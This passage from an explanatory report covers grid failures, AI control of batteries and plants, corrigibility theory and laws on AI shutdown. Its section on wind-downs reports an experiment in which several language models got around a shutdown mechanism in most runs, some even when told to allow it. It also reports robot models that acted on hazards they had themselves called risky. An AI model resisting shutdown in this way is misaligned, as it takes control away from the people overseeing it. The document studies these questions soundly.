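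Spain's grid could not absorb reactive power quickly enough. Many wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, so a plant that went from 100 to 50 MW also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high. Conventional stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but the rules did not specify how quickly, and a station that missed its target paid no penalty.

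The operators also had *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power. Earlier that day, they had disconnected some of these because the voltage was low while power swung back and forth across the grid. The operators damped these oscillations, but their measures left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. At 12:32 about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was connected. Staff had to connect the rest by hand, but the cascade took less than half a minute.

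| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | All alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The three losses add up to 2,010 MW. Continental Europe holds reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the missing power should have been manageable. The bigger problem was that the first disconnection left less equipment to absorb reactive power, so the voltage rose and more generators reached the level at which their protection disconnected them. The rising voltage also pushed itself higher, because the reactive power a line produces grows with the square of its voltage and is 21 percent higher at 440 kV than at 400 kV.

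There was little or no margin between normal operating voltage and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. Meyer-Tien reports in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage* that generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. An operator could therefore keep the voltage within the legal range and still reach the point where generators began to disconnect. ENTSO-E also found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid.

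Load shedding started in both countries, but disconnecting customers reduced the load on the lines, which increased the surplus of reactive power. The relays were responding to the falling frequency as designed, but their response could worsen the voltage problem that was disconnecting the generators. The panel recommends updating these defence plans to deal with fast voltage changes.

Power was fully back in Portugal after about 12 hours and in Spain after almost 16. The panel's account of the mechanism is well supported, but some details may never be clear. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel's admission that several plant owners had no fault recordings, so investigators could not establish why those plants disconnected. Some clocks were also too inaccurate to show the order of events that were a fraction of a second apart.

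ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said that the problem was voltage control, not renewables, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). That is a fair description of the technology, since inverters can control voltage very quickly if their owners program them to. But most of Spain's renewable plants were not doing so that day, and the rules did not require them to.

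### Rules for staying connected

*Ride-through* means staying connected to the grid during a disturbance. Rules usually specify how long a generator must stay connected at a given voltage or frequency. The further the voltage or frequency is from normal, the shorter the required time.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards for the United States and much of Canada. Its PRC-024 standard limits where owners may set their voltage and frequency protection. A plant could meet those limits and still drop out for another reason, such as a fault in the inverter's control software. PRC-029, which US regulators approved in July 2025, closes much of this gap for large wind, solar and battery plants by requiring them to ride through actual disturbances. Investigators can then check compliance in recordings from the plant.

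European Union rules require generators in continental Europe to stay connected indefinitely between 49 and 51 Hz, and for at least half an hour down to 47.5 Hz. All but the smallest must also stay connected through short voltage dips. The original 2016 rules covered dips in much more detail than sudden rises, a difference that turned out to matter in Spain.

Owners object that they have to pay if staying connected wrecks a turbine, while everyone else on the grid benefits. This objection is valid in extreme conditions, because a destroyed generator may take months to replace and can't help restore power after a blackout. PRC-029 therefore lets owners of existing plants claim exemptions for documented hardware limits.

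The objection is weaker where a protection setting is tighter than the equipment needs. An inverter has no turbine blades to protect, so nothing would have broken if the Californian inverters had waited a few seconds and measured the frequency again. Disconnecting early may not keep a plant running, because the plant stops anyway if the grid collapses. A reasonable rule would require owners to set protection close to the equipment's damage limits, with a delay based on how fast damage builds up, and to provide test data for any tighter setting.

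### Data centres that leave together

Large customers can disturb the balance too. If they disconnect, generators suddenly produce too much, and both frequency and voltage rise.

In July 2024 a fault hit a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Circuit breakers tried several times to restore the line, and each attempt caused another voltage dip. Backup systems at many data centres counted the dips and, after three in a minute, switched the computers to backup power until staff reconnected them by hand. This removed about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid, according to NERC's review, as cited in EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*. The wind turbines in South Australia had counted dips in a similar way eight years earlier.

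It happened again on a larger scale on 22 July 2026, when nearly 3.9 GW of data centres moved to their own generators after a routine fault, according to PJM (2026), which operates the largest US grid. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes the head of a sensor company who said the grid took about ten minutes to stabilise fully. PJM said that day that its reliability had not suffered, but in November it described the scale and speed of such events as a serious threat. Both statements can be true, because the grid withstood this loss of demand but might not withstand a much larger one.

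PJM serves about 10 GW of large computing loads, so nearly 40 percent of that load disconnected at once in the last event. PJM forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. If the same share of the resulting 40 GW disconnected, the grid would lose almost 16 GW of load. One local fault would probably not affect so many sites, but having managed the last event doesn't mean PJM could manage a larger one.

NERC first issued an advisory alert in September 2025, asking grid companies about their practices. Their answers showed that most lacked adequate procedures for these loads. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a stronger alert issued in May, set out seven "Essential Actions", including collecting data centres' protection settings, installing fault recorders and studying what happens when many sites drop out together.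 Companies had to report what they were doing but faced no penalty for not acting.

On 16 July 2026, six days before the second Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the drafts, which cover models, communication with grid operators, protection settings and recorders, but leave ride-through to a later standard. The drafts had passed their final industry ballot by mid-October (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM then submitted separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

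Rather than wait for the later NERC standard, PJM has proposed ride-through requirements for computing loads of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027, with a year for existing sites to comply. Data centres should find this easier than generators do, because their batteries can power the computers through a dip of less than a second. The important change is in how soon a site returns to grid power afterwards, since waiting for a technician leaves the grid unbalanced for much longer than a prompt return does. Henry points out in *Large Load Risk* that the return also needs limits, because demand that comes back too fast causes another disturbance.

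Both proposals leave out smaller sites. NERC's first criteria, proposed in April 2026, would have covered loads from 20 MW, but the later version starts at 50 MW. Thirty separate 40 MW sites with the same backup system could drop 1.2 GW at once, and none of them would be subject to the standards.

### AI controllers on the grid

Grid operators' public descriptions suggest that AI has little direct control over high-voltage grids. Operators use it mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine and to advise staff. Since 2019, the French transmission operator RTE has run competitions in which learned controllers reroute power on simulated grids. Protective relays and load shedding still mostly follow fixed thresholds, which engineers can check one by one. Learned controllers would have to be very reliable to replace them, because a mistake can spread to the whole grid before an operator can respond.

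Software already has more direct control over batteries. Tesla's Autobidder, for example, trades electricity and decides when large batteries charge and discharge. Companies also coordinate home batteries so that they act like one power station. In a July 2025 test in California, more than 100,000 home batteries supplied an average of 535 MW for two hours. A learned model could send the same commands, though the test did not depend on one. A company that stopped trusting such a model would have to halt it in every home.

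Suppose a model controls 500,000 home batteries on the example grid, each supplying 5 kW during the evening peak, for a total of 2.5 GW. The effect of halting the model depends on what each battery does when it stops receiving commands.

| Default without commands | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|
| Output drops to zero at once | The frequency starts to fall at 0.42 Hz per second |
| Output stays at its last value | Nothing at first, but many batteries run flat at about the same time |
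| Output fades to zero over 30 minutes | Other generators have to add about 83 MW a minute |

The first default is the most obvious meaning of "off", but it is the worst choice here. It would remove more power than the 1.5 GW station in the first example, and other generators might then disconnect as well. If the batteries were charging when the company halted the model, the grid would instead lose 2.5 GW of demand and the frequency would rise. A fleet of identical robotaxis that stops all at once also causes problems, because it blocks the roads its rescuers need, but a grid can fail much faster, within seconds.

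Germany found a similar hazard before it caused a blackout. Its rules had required small solar installations to disconnect at exactly 50.2 Hz. This was harmless with a few thousand roofs, but by about 2011 so many installations had the setting that a slight rise in frequency on a sunny day could have disconnected several gigawatts at once. The government ordered changes to more than 300,000 installations so that they would disconnect at different frequencies or reduce their output gradually.

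The same remedy suits an AI controller. Each battery's inverter should run a simple program that responds to the local frequency and fades the output when the model's commands stop. The fade and any later restart should begin at a random time in each home. If the model is endangering the grid, for instance by making all the batteries swing between charging and discharging, thirty minutes is too long, so the local program has to take over at once and hold the output steady before fading it.

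Grid operators could also cap the power that depends on any one controller at the largest sudden loss their reserves can cover. On a grid with reserves to cover a sudden loss of 1.5 GW, the model in the example could control at most 300,000 of the batteries. The cap would have to count products of every brand that use the same model or servers, because one faulty update or halt command could reach them all.

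## Whether a general-purpose AI controller can have a predefined safe state

The program in a home battery can gradually reduce the battery's output when commands stop because the engineers who wrote it knew it would control a battery. The developers of a general-purpose AI model don't know what it will control, since the same model may move a robot arm in the morning and run a pump in the afternoon. Turning the model off doesn't ensure that the equipment is safe, because the arm could be holding a knife over somebody's hand at the time.

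Defining a safe state in advance for a general-purpose controller requires a rule that specifies what condition each device the model might be running should reach when the model stops. The device makers could write this rule, or whoever decides what the model may do could write it. The AI could also work out what to do, either before anyone halts it or afterwards.

### One agent, three devices

Suppose an AI agent runs a small chemical works, controlling a batch reactor, a forklift and the ventilation of the hall they share. Someone halts the agent when the reactor is halfway through a batch that gives off heat and the forklift is in the doorway with a leaking drum of solvent.

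Each device has its own sensible safe state. The reactor stops taking in reactants but keeps stirring and cooling. The forklift brakes and stands still. The ventilation system turns off its fans and closes its dampers, because its installer had in mind a fire, which the fans would supply with air.

The hall is becoming explosive even though all three devices are in their safe states. The leak adds 0.2 cubic metres of vapour a minute to a hall of 1,000 cubic metres. While the fans replace 100 cubic metres of air a minute, the vapour levels off at 0.2 percent. If the vapour can ignite at 1 percent, the average concentration in the hall reaches that level 40 minutes after the fans stop, and the air near the drum reaches it much sooner. The forklift also blocks anyone who wants to remove the drum or check the reactor.

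Halting the agent may not end its influence either. If the agent has set a timer to reopen the reactor's feed at six o'clock, the timer will keep running.

### What alignment theory assumes about the off switch

Alignment researchers have mostly treated shutdown as a question of whether an AI has an incentive to let people switch it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. In their three-step model, the agent acts, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent pursues the goal U_N if they don't press the button and the goal U_S if they do.

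Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers already have U_S, a utility function meant to reward safe shutdown, though they call this assumption "unrealistic" in a footnote. They ask what an agent should do if the shutdown signal comes after it has begun constructing a building. Stopping its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking everything apart could require part of the agent to stay active for hours or days.

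The content of U_S matters in one of their main examples, *utility indifference*. To stop the agent from wanting to prevent or cause the button press, the designer adds a correction to U_S that makes both cases equally valuable to the agent:

correction = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if somebody presses)

Suppose the agent in the chemical works can keep cold water in reserve to quench the batch. The reserve reduces production from 100 to 99, but without it a shutdown ends in an accident valued at −1,000.

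| | Nobody presses | Somebody presses | Correction | Somebody presses, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With reserve | 99 | 0 | +99 | 99 |
| Without reserve | 100 | −1,000 | +1,100 | 100 |

The agent does better without the reserve in both cases, so it doesn't keep one. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not make even the smallest sacrifice to prepare for a shutdown. The correction removes the agent's reason to prepare for a shutdown along with its reason to resist one.

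A variant called *causal indifference* avoids this. The agent adds up the value of both cases and ignores its own influence on which one happens. With the reserve it scores 99 + 0 = 99, and without it 100 − 1,000 = −900, so it keeps the water. But this works only because someone included a penalty for the accident in U_S. If U_S only gave 10 points for being off, the agent would score 109 with the reserve and 110 without it, and would again leave the tank empty.

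*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses a different problem, which is that a robot may learn to avoid being shut down. In its example, a warehouse robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors, but people shut it down and carry it in whenever it rains. The robot may learn to stay inside or to disable its shutdown button. The paper proposes treating an interruption as a temporary policy that someone imposes on the robot, and making the robot learn as if it would never be interrupted again. Some standard learning algorithms already do this, and others need a small change.

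"Safely" here refers to what the agent learns. The definition has to hold for any interruption policy, including one that turns off the reactor's cooling. The results for standard algorithms also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is impossible once a reactor has burst. A result for an idealised agent drops that assumption, but it compares the agent with the best possible behaviour from its current state, so irreversible damage doesn't count against it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open the case closest to a wind-down, in which the agent knows in advance about an interruption and should arrange its tasks to keep the harm small.

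Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, do put the outcome of shutdown into the definition. They require three things of an agent:

- *obedience*: it shuts down when a person asks;
- *vigilance*: it ensures that the person asks whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping;
- *caution*: shutting it down leaves people, on average, no worse off than a neutral level.

An agent that meets all three requirements provably does no net harm on average. Caution is needed because an agent could obey every command and hide nothing, yet still be impossible to stop safely. Suppose the agent keeps the batch in a state that only it can control. A well-informed operator won't press the stop button, because pressing it would burst the reactor.

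Engineers would want a stricter version, because an agent can pass on average and still cause an occasional disaster. If shutdown is worth +1 in 99 cases out of 100 and −50 in the other, the average is +0.49 and the agent passes. Carey and Everitt allow for a measure of value that gives bad outcomes extra weight, but somebody has to choose that measure. They also admit that checking caution directly requires knowing what people value, and that anyone who knew this fully could tell the AI to maximise it. In a plant, physical limits can replace some of that knowledge. "The batch stays below 120 °C after a stop" is much easier to check than "people are no worse off".

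They mention that switching off a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and that the definition of shutdown has received little attention. Later proposals still largely neglect that definition. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks deference to people first among an agent's goals and the ordinary task last. Its proof that people benefit assumes caution "by design", and in an earlier part of the analysis the off action leads from any state to a "null state" where nothing further happens. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for making an agent with any goal accept updates, but an agent's willingness to stop does not make a hot batch safe.

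*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024), by Goldstein and Robinson, goes further and proposes giving an AI shutdown as its goal, partly because shutdown is easier to define than the alternatives. That is plausible for a program on a server, but an agent with this goal that ran a physical process and had access to its own off button would press it, possibly in the middle of a batch.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) comes closer to how engineers think, because it defines the problem relative to circumstances, each of which may call for different shutdown behaviour. The paper then concentrates on circumstances in which carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, where an immediate stop is usually the obvious choice. For a reactor or a forklift, most of the work is determining which circumstances apply and how the system should shut down in them.

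### A safe state built into each device

In the most conventional approach, each device has a small program at its interface that takes over when commands stop. The device's maker has tested the program, which, like a plant's safety instrumented system, doesn't depend on the AI.

Robot developers already rely on this approach. When Google DeepMind introduced its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it described connecting them to robot-specific, low-level safety controllers that handle collisions, contact forces and balance. The robot's maker, who knows how the arm brakes, therefore largely determines the stopped state without knowing what the arm will be carrying.

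In the chemical works, the approach fails because the fans and the forklift have safe states that conflict. Setting the fans to keep running would solve the problem with the drum but do harm in a fire. A smoke detector and a vapour sensor could switch the fans between the two settings. That is a good solution, but it is specific to this hall. The fans' maker could not have supplied it, because the maker didn't know that a forklift would bring in solvent.

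### Only situations with a known way out

A separate program could prevent the conflict by rejecting any command that would lead to a situation from which the devices couldn't reach a joint safe state by themselves. Simplex applies this test to a single vehicle. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) makes a similar theoretical suggestion, which is to meet Carey and Everitt's caution condition by counting a state as safe only if the agent shuts down harmlessly there.

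For the chemical works, the rules might be that the forklift may not carry solvent while a batch is reacting, and that the fans stay on whenever solvent is in the hall, unless there is smoke. The first rule is restrictive, because if batches react for six hours of an eight-hour shift, all the solvent has to move in the other two.

The rules also have to cover events the agent doesn't cause. A drum can start leaking on its own, so the program must treat every drum as if it might leak. Somebody can park a lorry across the forklift's exit after the agent has relied on it. The program therefore has to keep checking for such changes and start the wind-down while a second way out remains.

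The larger drawback is lost generality, because the agent could use only those combinations of devices for which engineers had already worked out a way to reach a safe state. That seems acceptable in a factory, where new equipment arrives a few times a year. But a household robot encounters new objects every day, so it would need broad rules, such as never lifting a hot pan without a clear surface within reach.

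### A wind-down plan that a simpler system can run

The AI knows things that no preset can take into account, such as which drum is leaking. It could use this knowledge to keep a current wind-down plan and hand it to a simpler program, which would run the plan if the AI stopped. In the chemical works the plan might be:

1. Run the fans at full speed.
2. Drive the forklift out of the doorway into the yard and lower the drum.
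3. Stop the feed and cool the batch to 40 °C.
4. Turn the fans off when the vapour sensor has read zero for ten minutes.

The plan resolves the conflict between the devices without the AI running. But someone has to verify the plan first, because the AI changes the fallback by writing it, and an untested change to a fallback destroyed the Hitomi satellite.

A simple checker can compare the forklift's route with a map. Checking the third step takes a simulation of the batch, which requires information about what is in the vessel. If the AI supplies that information and gets it wrong, both the plan and the check will be wrong, so the checker needs its own scales and thermometers. A second copy of the same AI would tend to make the same mistakes. A human chemist would be a better checker, but would take minutes to read the plan, which may be out of date by then.

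How quickly a plan becomes outdated depends on the device. The forklift's route may be clear now and have a person on it three seconds later, so the forklift needs its own sensor to stop for people regardless of the plan. The batch changes more slowly. Suppose quenching takes 1.5 tonnes of cold water for each tonne of batch, and the batch weighs 2 tonnes and grows by 50 kg a minute. A plan that orders 3 tonnes of water is correct when the AI writes it, but ten minutes later the batch weighs 2.5 tonnes and needs 3.75 tonnes of water.

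A plan that orders 1.5 times the measured weight lasts longer, but if the tank holds 4 tonnes, even this plan fails after about 13 minutes, when the batch passes 2.67 tonnes. Every plan therefore needs an expiry condition. Here, the simpler program should close the feed before the batch reaches 2.67 tonnes, unless the AI has had a new plan approved. This also avoids relying on the AI's motives to keep the plan up to date, which would be unwise, as the example of utility indifference suggests.

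### Letting the AI wind things down

The AI could also carry out the wind-down itself. It is the most capable controller available and can respond to events that no stored plan covers. But people may be halting it because they no longer trust it, so whether it should do this depends on the reason for the halt. An agent can probably finish cooling the batch if its permission has expired or its developer is replacing it with a newer version, but it should not choose the next manoeuvre if it has just driven a forklift into a drum for no apparent reason.

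Some evidence suggests that models do not always accept shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models solved a list of maths problems and learned partway through that requesting another problem would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When they were instructed to allow it, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

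Thorstad considers this weak evidence for catastrophic risk, because the study used one task in which nothing harmful was at stake. In a follow-up by two Google DeepMind researchers, three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to shut down or gave the reason. All these models date from 2025. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests at different points in existing benchmark tasks and recorded work with developers, which makes newer models easier to test.

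Tests like these don't transfer directly to physical systems. In a maths test, an agent that keeps working after a shutdown request is resisting. In the chemical works, an agent that keeps working for 40 minutes may be cooling the batch because stopping at once could cause an explosion. A useful test would need to specify which actions after the request are part of a safe shutdown.

Training an AI not to resist shutdown can create the opposite problem. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple simulated agents to have no preference between futures of different lengths, so that they wouldn't try to prolong their own operation. Thorstad objects that longer futures are often better and that such agents sacrifice performance. They could also be unsafe, because an agent that fully met this condition would not prefer a 40-minute wind-down to stopping immediately.

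### Robots that stop partway, or don't

*Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested stopping partway through a physical task. A *vision-language-action* (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. The researchers took models trained with other methods not to perform a forbidden task, and gave them control of a simulated arm already partway through it. Some models that never turned on a stove when they started the task from the beginning did so in every run when they took over halfway. Others left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding.

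Liu and colleagues then trained a model to respond to a forbidden task by keeping the arm still and the gripper as it was.

| Model taking over partway | Finished the forbidden task | Dropped or knocked over an object, or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Trained to return the arm to its home position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Trained to hold still | 1.3% | 0% |

The model that learned to hold still kept most of its other skills, with success rates of 97 and 93 percent on permitted tasks in the two sets that the researchers measured in detail. But they included only tasks in which a script that commanded no movement had already prevented both completion and accidents. A short program at the arm's interface should therefore do at least as well on those tasks as the retrained model, and it would still work if the model failed. Liu and colleagues note that other situations, such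 as holding an unstable object, may call for putting the object down or moving away. They leave those cases to future work.

A robot that winds down its own task also has to notice dangers that nobody mentions. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models control of a simulated arm in 91 hazardous household scenes. In one, the model was told to close a microwave, but a cat was in the way of the door. They also asked twelve general-purpose models, without giving them control, whether carrying out each instruction would be risky.

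| Model | Called the instruction risky | Refused it for safety when in control | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 72% | 26% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88% | 72% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89% | 57% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96% | 13% | 63% |
| All twelve | – | 27% | 37% |

In the remaining runs, the models did not refuse for safety reasons or cause harm, usually because they failed at the task. GPT-6 Astra correctly said that closing the microwave was risky, but then closed it and hit the cat. In about half of the harmful runs, the model's written reasoning never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the rate of harm from 37 to 30 percent.

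The simulator could detect a dangerous arrangement, such as a box on a lit burner, but not whether anything burned. Even so, the results are discouraging for a wind-down that depends on the AI's judgement, because "park the forklift" can sound as harmless as "close the microwave". They provide little evidence about changing course midway through a task, since 88 percent of the safety refusals came before the arm moved.

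The eight vision-language-action (VLA) models in the same test almost never declined to act, and most caused little harm only because they couldn't do the tasks. Further training on harmless scenes made one of them, π0.5, better at the tasks and raised its harm rate from 19 to 35 percent. *HazardArena* (2026) pairs safe and unsafe versions of a scene that require the same movements, to separate ability from judgement.

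An AI-led wind-down is therefore best used as a first attempt, with a time limit and a simpler fallback ready to take over. The works would still need either presets that don't conflict or a stored plan.

### Whether anyone needs a general safe state

There is a good argument that no general safe state can exist. Ventilation fans should be off during a fire but on during a solvent leak, so no fixed setting suits both. Sensors can distinguish a fire from a leak, but any set of sensors will give the same readings in some pairs of situations that need opposite responses. Any fallback rule based on those readings will be wrong in one of the two situations. A general-purpose AI makes such pairs more likely because it can use devices in ways nobody anticipated when choosing the sensors.

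One argument is that a general-purpose AI controller doesn't need a predefined safe state. A human operator is also a general-purpose controller, and engineers have never defined a universal safe state for when an operator faints. Instead, they build protection into each machine. A forklift has a switch that stops it when the driver leaves the seat, and a reactor has its own shutdown system. Factories with machines from different manufacturers work this way, and whoever installs the machines checks how they affect each other.

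This reply is convincing for a robot arm in a fenced cell. It is weaker for the chemical works, because human operators are rarely all incapacitated at once. If the forklift driver collapses, someone else is still watching the reactor and can open a window. Halting the one agent that runs all three devices leaves them all without a controller at the same time, and no maker has tested that combination.

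The amount of extra work depends on how many devices affect each other. Ten devices with four possible conditions each have more than a million joint conditions, far too many to examine one at a time. If conflicts arise only between pairs of devices, there are 45 pairs with 16 combinations each, or 720 cases, which a small team could work through. Keeping devices from affecting each other, for instance by storing solvent in a separate building, shortens the list further.

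The team could then disconnect the agent from everything at once at awkward moments, such as when there is water in the drums and the reactor. Whenever the agent gained control of a new device, they would have to repeat the exercise for whatever that device could affect.

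## What laws on AI shutdown ask for and what they should specify

The owner of the chemical works could learn a lot by disconnecting the agent at awkward moments, but hardly any law on AI shutdown would require such a test. Most of these laws and bills cover turning off the model but don't specify what the equipment should do next.

### The EU's undefined safe state

The EU's AI Act at least mentions the end condition. Article 14 applies to *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. The people who oversee such a system must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of 27 July 2026). They might do this with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state".

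The EU AI Act does not define "safe state", and Article 14 leaves unclear what has to be safe. It applies the term to the AI system, which may be only a program, whereas engineers apply it to the machine or process under control. A supplier could argue that its program meets the requirement by saving its data and exiting cleanly, even if the robot arm it was running then drops an engine block. A regulator could reply that Article 14 exists to reduce risks to health and safety, so the arm must be safe too. The regulator has the better argument, but the supplier needs to know the answer while designing the stop.

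The duty also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". This wording allows for systems that must keep running, such as a voltage controller on a grid, but a supplier could also use it to avoid building a proper stop because it is expensive. The duty falls on the *provider*, the company that supplies the AI system. The provider can build the stop in or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to take. In the chemical works, the provider wouldn't know about the forklift. Only the deployer could work out a joint safe state for all three devices, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to do so.

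The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the start of these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety rules, including those on where an automated car may stop.

Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, is much more specific about stopping. A normal stop must bring the machine safely to rest and then cut the energy to its actuators. If the actuators must stay powered, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and trigger protective movements where necessary. A power failure must not make the machine drop what it is holding.

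The regulation also requires that when machines work together, their stop controls can stop connected equipment if its continued operation could be dangerous. This would help if a conveyor kept feeding parts into a stopped press, but not in the chemical works, where the danger came from fans that stopped when they should have kept running.

### Montana's missing stop

Montana considered a stronger rule for critical infrastructure in 2025 and then dropped it. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as introduced, mainly protected people's right to own and use computers, but one section covered facilities under AI control. It would have required the deployer to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", and to consider the disruption a full shutdown might cause before starting one. The deployer would also have had to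 test a fallback plan for keeping the facility running without the AI, and review it every year.

This put the duty on the organisation that knows the equipment. Its weakness was that it assumed a system would be safe once humans took control. A handover can fail even with trained pilots in their seats, and a power grid can collapse before an operator has time to act.

As enacted, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) only requires the deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts. The deployer has no duty to disable the AI, return control to people or test a fallback. One of the frameworks the law names is "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.

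A general policy is easier for a small utility to write, and a good one would include a fallback. But the law requires the policy "after deploying the system", when the AI is already running the facility and it is harder to add a missing valve or backup controller.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives that would give the Department of Homeland Security power over the largest AI models. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

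The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July, imposes some firm duties and lists other matters that the Secretary of Homeland Security only has to consider when writing the rules.

| Measure | Status in the draft |
|---|---|
| Stop *inference*, the running of the model | Companies must be able to do it |
| End or suspend users' access | Companies must be able to do it |
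| Shut down the technology | Companies must be able to do it |
| Report an incident within 15 days | Companies must do it |
| Slow the model or disable one of its capabilities | The secretary must consider requiring the ability |
| Move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version | The secretary must consider requiring the ability |
| Avoid disrupting critical infrastructure | The secretary must consider the risk |

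The draft does not define "shut down", though it defines other terms, such as "red-teaming". Its definition of an AI system includes hardware that operates autonomously by using AI, so a robot might count as an AI system, not just the model that runs it. An order to shut down the robot could then mean halting its model, cutting its power or bringing it to rest.

The provision on backup systems comes closest to engineering practice, but the secretary could consider backups and decide against them. An earlier version of the model is also a doubtful fallback. It may share the fault that prompted the order, and if the plant has changed since engineers last used that version, nobody knows how it will behave there.

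The secretary may issue an emergency order only after deciding that a *covered incident* has occurred outside structured testing. Such an incident can be unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown instruction and concealment from a monitor also count, even if nobody has been hurt. The order must be proportionate to the incident, and a company that defies it faces a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

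After an order, the company must tell users as soon as practicable how the order might affect them. The draft sets no warning period, so if the order halted the agent in the chemical works, the owner might get the message while the solvent vapour was building up. The company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The draft gives no such right to the owner of the works, or to a hospital or water utility that depends on the model.

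Many physical systems would fall outside the bill. The model at the ENEOS plant in Yokkaichi probably cost far less than $100 million in computing, and a plant that runs its own model for its own use doesn't offer it to others. The bill would matter most to owners who rent a large general-purpose model over the internet.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

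### California's recommendations

California may act first. CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* that a September 2026 executive order asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one. The state published the experts' recommendations on 18 November. Under them, companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

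The state would use this power when a company refuses to contain its own system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, which is better evidence than a statement that they can. But a successful test in a data centre shows only that the model stops, so somebody would still have to test the pumps, robots and vehicles that the model controls.

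These are recommendations, and California's legislators cannot introduce new bills until 7 December. Federal law could limit those bills. Broadband Breakfast reports that a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would as introduced bar states from imposing new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This ban would affect other parts of California's plan more clearly than the shutdown power.

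### June 2026: two models go offline for everyone

The US government has already caused one large shutdown without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. The CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) says the directive did not order a general shutdown. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic turned off both models for all customers anyway to make sure it complied.

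The directive arrived in the afternoon, and by 10:36 p.m. AP had reported in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) that the models were offline. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reported that they came back after nearly three weeks, when the department lifted the controls.

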